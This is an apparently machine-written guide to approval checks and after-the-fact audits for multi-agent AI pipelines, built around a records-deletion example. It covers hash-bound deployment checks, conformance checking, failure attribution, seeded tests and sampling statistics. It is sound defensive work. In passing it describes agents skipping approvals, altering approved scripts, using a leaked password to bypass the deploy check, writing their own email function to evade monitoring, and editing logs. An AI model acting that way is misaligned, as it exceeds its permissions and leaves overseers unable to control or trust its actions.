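| Grant | Approving reviews, if required | Approval from one listed reviewer | Not required by default |
| Premise | Shared starting point of the branches, if the optional setting is on | Only through added rules | Only through added rules |
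| Dependency | Required tests | Other deployment rules | A request can wait for earlier ones to succeed |
| Binding | Approved edits, if the optional setting is on | A job, not the exact changes it makes | Permitted types of request and targets, with no approval to compare |
| Eligibility | No pending or rejected review of the same code in another open pull request | A rejected job can't continue | Permitted repositories |

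The records company could combine all three. The coding agent would propose its script through an agentic workflow, a reviewer would approve it on a protected branch, and the operations lead would approve the deployment. None of these features checks whether the legal clearance is still valid, so the company would have to add that check itself.

### One changed line in the deletion script

Suppose the operations lead approves version A of the script, which deletes records older than 24 months. An agent then changes one line so that version B deletes records older than 12 months. The company's own check might look like this:

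```python
def deploy(release_id):
    with database.transaction():
        a = approvals.lock(release_id)
        script, settings = load_files(a)

        require(a.live and not a.used)                    # grant
        require(legal_clearance() == a.legal_clearance)   # premise
        require(backup_test_passed(a))                    # dependency
        require(sha256(script) == a.script_hash)          # binding
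        require(sha256(settings) == a.settings_hash)      # binding
        require(database.name == a.database)              # binding
        require(not run_cancelled(release_id))            # eligibility

        a.used = True
        database.run(script, settings)
```

The approval is live, the clearance is unchanged and the backup works, so the first three checks pass. The next one fails because version B has a different hash. The program stops before it deletes anything, and the agent has to ask for a new approval. This works only if the database holds and locks every fact that might change during the transaction. Facts held elsewhere would need a reservation.

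The same edit would have different results in the other systems:

- A guarded commit would refuse it under the work-product condition.
- A protected branch would cancel the approval if the agent made the edit before the merge and the optional setting was on. With the setting off, version B could merge under the approval of version A. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation, recommends the setting for this reason.
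- A deployment environment might not notice. If the approved job downloads the newest script when it starts, it could run version B. The job should download the exact version that the lead approved.
- An agentic workflow would accept version B as an ordinary request if its format and target were valid.

The separate settings hash catches a changed cut-off in the settings file, the loophole described earlier. Without this hash, every check in the program would pass despite the change.

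### Actions that the checks don't stop

An approval check covers only the actions that go through it. If an engineer leaves the database password in an old script, an agent that finds it can delete records without calling `deploy`. Before relying on the check, the company should look for ways around it, including administrators' exemptions and backup tools that can overwrite live data.

The check also misses any fact that nobody listed. Lee and Lee tested 90 small edits to a data-sharing agreement. Six left the text alone and changed only how sensitive a field was supposed to be. All six changed what the system allowed, but a program that looked for risky changes in the text passed every one. The records company has a similar weakness if its script skips customers with an open dispute. An agent that changes a customer's dispute status from "open" to "closed" exposes that customer's records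 to deletion, even though the script and its approval stay the same. Changes to that status would need their own approval.

The check will also accept false information from a trusted system. When Santos-Grueiro altered the component that looks up current facts so that it returned false information, the first check accepted the action in all three test systems. An agent shouldn't be able to write to the systems that record clearances, backup tests or approvals.

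Finally, an approval can pass every check, such as having a valid signature, and still be a mistake. Moving the records to separate storage for a month before deleting them would give the company time to discover the mistake.

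## Auditing a pipeline for unapproved changes

A company can build every check described so far and still miss unapproved changes, because an engineer may misconfigure a check or an agent may find a way around it. An audit compares what the pipeline did with what people had approved. For the records company, it has five steps:

1. List every consequential action in the period, such as deletions, merges and messages to customers. Take the list from the systems that the actions changed. The database's own log will show a deletion even if an agent ran it without calling `deploy`.
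2. Trace each action back to its sources, from the release through the commit and the plan to the research note.
3. Find every change of category along the way, including changes that nobody labelled, such as a script that an agent wrote from a draft.
4. Match each promotion to an approval record that covers it and was in force at the time.
5. Explain every gap. Perhaps nobody approved the promotion, perhaps the software failed to log the approval, or perhaps the company's rules don't cover the case.

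The fourth step needs the facts as they stood when each action ran. In their benchmark of bank checks, Li and Wang replay each run against a fresh copy of the data and test each rule against the state at the moment of the action. An auditor who used only today's approvals would wrongly report a release as unapproved if the operations lead withdrew approval a week after the release ran, and would miss a release that the lead approved only after it ran.

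### Comparing the log with the permitted sequence

*Conformance checking* automates much of this comparison. It comes from process mining, which studies how organisations work by analysing their event logs. An event log records which activity happened, when, and in which case. At the records company, a case could be one job, such as reducing the cost of stored customer data. The events of one case, in order, form a *trace*.

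Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, describe three main methods:

- Rule-based checking tests each trace against rules such as "run the script at most once".
- Token replay moves a marker through a diagram of the process as each event occurs. If a required activity is missing from the trace, the software adds a token there, records the gap and continues.
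- Alignment finds the permitted sequence closest to the trace and lists the differences.

Suppose the coding agent writes the deletion script straight from the planning agent's draft, and neither the reviewer nor the operations lead notices. The alignment would look like this:

| Permitted sequence | Event log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning agent proposes steps | Monday 09:00 | Match |
| Lawyer gives clearance | Monday 14:10 | Match |
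| Data owner approves plan | – | Missing from log |
| Coding agent writes script | Monday 14:30 | Match |
| Reviewer approves commit | Tuesday 10:05 | Match |
| Operations lead approves release | Thursday 16:00 | Match |
| Release agent runs script | Saturday 23:00 | Match |

The opposite kind of difference is an event that the permitted sequence doesn't contain, such as an edit to the script after the review. In the standard scheme of van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, each difference of either kind costs 1 and each match costs nothing. The best alignment is the cheapest one, and its cost gives a *fitness* score:

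fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost if nothing matched).

Here the log has six events and the permitted sequence has seven, so the fitness is 1 − 1/13 ≈ 0.92.

That is a high score for a deletion the data owner never approved. Van der Aalst and colleagues give an example in which fitness is 0.8 although fewer than a third of 1,391 cases followed the process completely. Most of the others still shared many of its steps.

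Their method allows a higher cost for skipping an important step, but this helps less than one might expect. If each of the three approvals in the example costs *w* and the other four steps cost 1, the fitness is

1 − *w* / (5*w* + 8),

which stays above 0.8 however large *w* is. Averaging hides the problem further. With standard costs, a log of 1,000 jobs in which only this one skipped an approval would score above 0.9999. The company should therefore investigate every missing approval that the alignment finds, whatever the overall score.

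The alignment also understates the damage, because the table shows one gap but all three promotions are in doubt. The reviewer was supposed to see an approved plan before approving the commit, but no such plan existed, and the release depended on that commit. An alignment that compares only the names of activities would also accept the owner's approval of an older plan. Rehse and colleagues note that a process model can specify who performs each activity, what data it uses and any time limits, all of which an audit of approvals needs.

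The permitted sequence should come from the company's table of promotions. Process-mining software can also derive a sequence from past logs, but if agents often skipped the owner's approval, the derived sequence would allow the skip, and every skip would have perfect fitness.

Berti and van der Aalst (2020) explain in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* that alignment scales poorly as traces get longer and processes more complex, and they offer a faster form of token replay. An agent can take thousands of steps in one job, so it may be simplest to keep only the promotions, approvals and consequential actions in the log before aligning it.

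### Conformance checks on agents' logs

Many companies already have logs they could use for an audit. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) used distributed traces, a standard kind of software log, and noted that many organisations collect them anyway. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) applied process mining to agents' runs to show where their behaviour varied.

*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller version, built for a simulated coffee shop where four agents took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled refunds. Eighteen practitioners used the system and produced 371 traces, some with deliberately induced failures. The researchers converted each model call, tool call and transfer between agents into a standard format that existing process-mining tools can read. An audit of categories would also need each transfer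 record to include the work product's hash and its category before and after the transfer.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, wrote a language for rules about the order and content of tool calls. Each rule has a weight, and the score for a run is

1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules).

In a test of seven models on artificial procedures that needed between 2 and 50 tool calls, every model did worst on the overall order of the calls. That is discouraging for a company that relies on agents to remember that approval comes before release.

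The software can also apply the same rules to a proposed call before it runs, but it can't evaluate some rules that early. For example, if a withdrawal must eventually lead to a notice to the release agent, the software can't report a breach while the notice might still arrive. A company therefore needs an audit afterwards even if it checks every action in advance.

Blocking a forbidden call with a warning improved compliance for five of the seven models. The software still let the call through if the agent repeated it with the same arguments. Agents rarely repeated the call, but no company should allow this override for a permanent deletion.

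### Why the audit has to include handoffs

An agent can break rules and still finish a job correctly. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs of three models on τ-bench's simulated airline and shop tasks, and found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. A model made these judgements. The violations also include telling customers the wrong policy, so the figures don't measure skipped approvals. But they suggest that an auditor who checks only results will miss many violations.

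Some violations don't appear in any single action. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Either step may be harmless alone, but together they may leak confidential data.

Handoffs can also be damaged while the executor still behaves acceptably, as the earlier experiment with authorisation prompts found. In another comparison by Sun and colleagues, lightly summarised handoffs deactivated 25% of blockers but led to no forbidden actions. Normal handoffs deactivated every blocker, and 54.2% of those runs ended in a forbidden action. An auditor reading the light summaries would have had a warning before any forbidden action occurred.

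Reading handoffs also helps identify which agent to fix. When a summary in Li and Wang's bank lost a fact and a later agent then broke the rule, changing that agent's instructions would not have restored the fact.

An auditor can sample handoffs and compare what each agent received with what it wrote. Each restriction in the input should still have all four fields of a blocker in the output. The auditor should be able to trace each permission in the output to someone with authority who gave it.

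### Finding the agent and step responsible

Ordinary code can find the first promotion without an approval record. To find out why it happened, someone usually has to read what the agents wrote. Researchers are trying to automate this step through *failure attribution*, which means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods for tracing failures on 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Given the complete log and the task's correct answer, the best method that only read logs identified the agent responsible 65.9% of the time and the step responsible 30.3% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and configuration details, its step accuracy fell to 17%. Rerunning the system to test likely causes raised step accuracy only to 33.3%. A company should therefore log what each agent received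 as well as what it produced.

Newer models do better on some tests. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, with Anthropic's Opus 5, its method identified the step responsible for a failure 55.2% of the time and the responsible agent 71.2% of the time on the machine-generated half of the Who&When benchmark. On the hand-built half, the figures were 29.3% and 63.8%.

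Such scores need a baseline. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step as the point of failure was right 67% to 96% of the time on test sets where most agents had simply given up. This rule works without using any of the steps' content because it matches the convention annotators use for such failures. On the machine-generated half of Who&When, always naming the first step is right only 15.9% of the time, so the 55.2% score reflects real skill.

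A failure may also not trace back to a single step. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures of a customer-service agent, only 66 had a step after which success was impossible. In another set of 143 runs that they cite, 81% had more than one marked error.

An audit's findings also depend on how it defines responsibility. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* assigns a failure to the earliest point where it became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching an earlier mistake, the paper holds the later agent responsible. By that definition, the reviewer is responsible for the missing plan approval if it had to check for one, even though the coding agent skipped the approval. An audit should report both the skipped approval and the missed check, because the company has to fix both.

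### Using a model as the auditor

Models are most useful for comparing handoffs, which fixed rules do badly, but some models are much less reliable than others. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model whether customer-service runs had failed, it classified 99% of them as failures. Even its confidence didn't separate failures from successes better than chance.

Letting the auditor investigate can help. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a model decided whether the agent or the task was at fault when a coding task failed. The best version could run code and tests, and it agreed with human annotators nearly as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929). Weaker models tended to blame the task and defend the agent with plausible arguments. In an audit of approvals, the equivalent mistake would be to decide that the data owner must have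 meant to approve the plan.

The company should therefore use code, rather than the model, to match approval records, and give the model access to the original messages. It can measure the model's error rate by including handoffs that people have already judged to be sound or damaged, with some of each.

### Testing the pipeline deliberately

An audit of past work covers only situations that arose. Tests can create rarer ones, but they should run in a copy of the pipeline that cannot reach real systems, because several of the incidents described earlier began as tests.

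A *paired test* uses two copies of the environment that differ only in one category. A harmless script is a release in one copy and a draft in the other.

| Release | Draft | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Refused | The pipeline respects the category |
| Runs | Runs | The pipeline ignores the category |
| Refused | Refused | The pipeline is too strict, or something else is broken |
| Refused | Runs | The pipeline misreads the category |

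As in EAL-Bench, a pipeline can't pass by refusing everything. Li and Wang's bank tasks include a similar small change. Lowering a company's stake in a customer's business from 26% to 24% reverses the correct action.

In a *seeded test*, the company plants a draft that nobody will ever approve. The draft might be a polished plan to delete records from an invented database. The company then searches every later commit, release, message and memory note for the database's name. An invented name works better than an unusual phrase because an agent may reword the phrase but has to keep the name for the plan to make sense.

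Seeded errors can measure how often automatic checks catch mistakes, as they can for human reviewers. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. The company could replay a real job up to a handoff, delete the words "pending legal review" and see whether any later check catches the deletion. If the checks catch 16 of 20 such errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%.

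Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in *Who&When Pro* that let simple predictors match or beat GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, without comparing steps. On another benchmark, a classifier that read one turn at a time beat GPT-4.1 on inserted errors but lost to it on natural failures. The company should base its planted errors on mistakes found in its own past audits where it can.

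A *withdrawal test* cancels an approval while a job is running. The tester should try it before a handoff, after the handoff but before the final check, and immediately after that check. The pipeline should refuse the action in the first two cases. In the third, a reservation may still allow the action until the reservation expires. As a control, the tester can withdraw an unrelated approval, which should not stop the job.

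If a test fails, same-snapshot replay can help to show whether the wording of a handoff caused the failure.

### How many promotions to check

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen promotions and finds no violations. If the true rate of violations is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. To get the limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 promotions without a violation.

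This assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. In the experiment with signed requirements described earlier, code caught 78.7% of bad decisions. If the auditor catches violations at the same rate, the limit rises from 0.99% to about 1.3% (0.0099 / 0.787).

The calculation also treats promotions as independent. If the 300 promotions came from 100 jobs with three each, one bad handoff might have affected all three in a job. Counting jobs is then safer, but finding no violations in 100 jobs only limits the share of faulty jobs to about 3%.

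Random sampling is a poor way to find rare but serious actions. If 10 of 10,000 promotions authorised permanent deletions, a sample of 300 would miss all 10 about 74% of the time. The company should check every promotion of that kind and sample the rest.

An automatic check can cover all 10,000, but then false alarms become a problem. Suppose there are 50 violations and the check catches 78.7% of them, or about 39. The table shows how the value of an alert depends on how often the check flags a legitimate promotion.

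| Legitimate promotions flagged | Real violations flagged | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39 | 498 | 7% |
| 1% | 39 | 100 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 39 | 10 | 80% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, someone who spends ten minutes on each alert needs about 90 hours to find the 39 violations. Naagarajan and Streif report similar figures for a monitor that measures how unusual an agent's internal activity is. When it flagged 10% of good runs, 25% of its alerts were real if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did. They recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

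Matching approval records by code should produce far fewer false alarms than judging text, if the records are complete. It makes sense to run that match on every promotion and use the noisier checks to choose which handoffs to read.

### Missing events and actions outside the log

In an alignment, an approval that nobody gave looks the same as one the software failed to record. The auditor can distinguish them by checking the approval service's own records. If the approval is there, the logging needs repair; otherwise, the promotion was unapproved. Numbering events in sequence also helps, because a jump from 212 to 214 shows that an event is missing.

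Some actions never enter the pipeline's log. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own email function, bypassing the email tool that the company monitors. Comparing the pipeline's totals with those in another system's log can reveal unlogged actions. If the database's log has 31 deletion commands and the pipeline's log has 30, someone has to explain the extra one. The comparison fails if an agent can edit both logs, so at least one should be in a system that no agent can write to.

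As with provenance records, software rather than the agents should write the log. In Li and Wang's benchmark, the code that connects the agents adds the name of the agent that made each tool call.

The log should also include the monitor's alerts and what people did about them. Naagarajan and Streif warn that someone could use a cheap monitor to find failed runs and leave them out without saying so. If the alerts are in the log, removing one leaves a visible gap.

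Legal duties may affect how a company keeps these logs. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Kaptein and colleagues describe high-risk systems as those that make or support consequential decisions affecting people's rights, safety or access to services. An agent that decides who gets a bank loan could qualify, while one that routinely deletes old records probably wouldn't. Kaptein and colleagues wrote that these rules take effect in August 2026, but the European Commission had already proposed a delay, so companies need to check which date now applies.

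Data-protection law also limits what a log may contain. An audit log that copied every deleted customer record would defeat the purpose of the deletion. Record counts, script identifiers and approval hashes are usually enough for an audit.

### Responding to a finding

Suppose the audit finds the missing plan approval on Friday, the day before the script is due to run. The company should respond in this order:

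1. Stop dependent work. Suspend the release and anything else that relies on the unapproved plan, and save the logs and the agents' memories before anyone changes them.
2. Trace the descendants. Follow the provenance links forward from the draft to everything that agents made from it. Here that includes the script, the commit and the release, but perhaps also a cost forecast and a memory note saying that the company deletes records after 24 months. Search for copies that have no links, such as text that someone pasted into a message.
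3. Demote or reverse. Return each work product to the last category that it validly held. The proposed steps and the script both become drafts, and the memory note needs correcting or removing. If the script has already run, restore the records from the backup.
4. Repair the boundary. Find out why the coding agent could start from a draft and why `approve_commit` accepted a script without an approved plan. Fix both, then rerun the job from just before the handoff to confirm that the pipeline now stops.

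If the data owner decides the plan was sensible, they can approve it and the job can restart from there. The approval permits future use, but the audit should still report the earlier promotion as unapproved.

When nobody can tell exactly where a job went wrong, the method in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) can narrow the error to a range of consecutive steps. It scores past failures whose decisive error is known and uses those scores to set a cut-off. With 99 past failures and a confidence level of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th-smallest score. The range for a new failure then has at least a 90% chance of containing the decisive error, provided that the new failure resembles the old ones, which may not be true after a change of model.

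The researchers then returned the agents to a point before the range and let them try again. This works for plans and code still inside the pipeline, but it can't recall an email or restore records after the backups have expired. In those cases the company has to limit the harm in other ways, for example by telling the people affected.

A single violation should also prompt a wider search. If an auditor finds one in a random sample of 300 from 10,000 promotions, the best estimate is about 33 in total, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to about 180. The company should check every promotion that crossed the same boundary, starting with those that led to actions it can still reverse.
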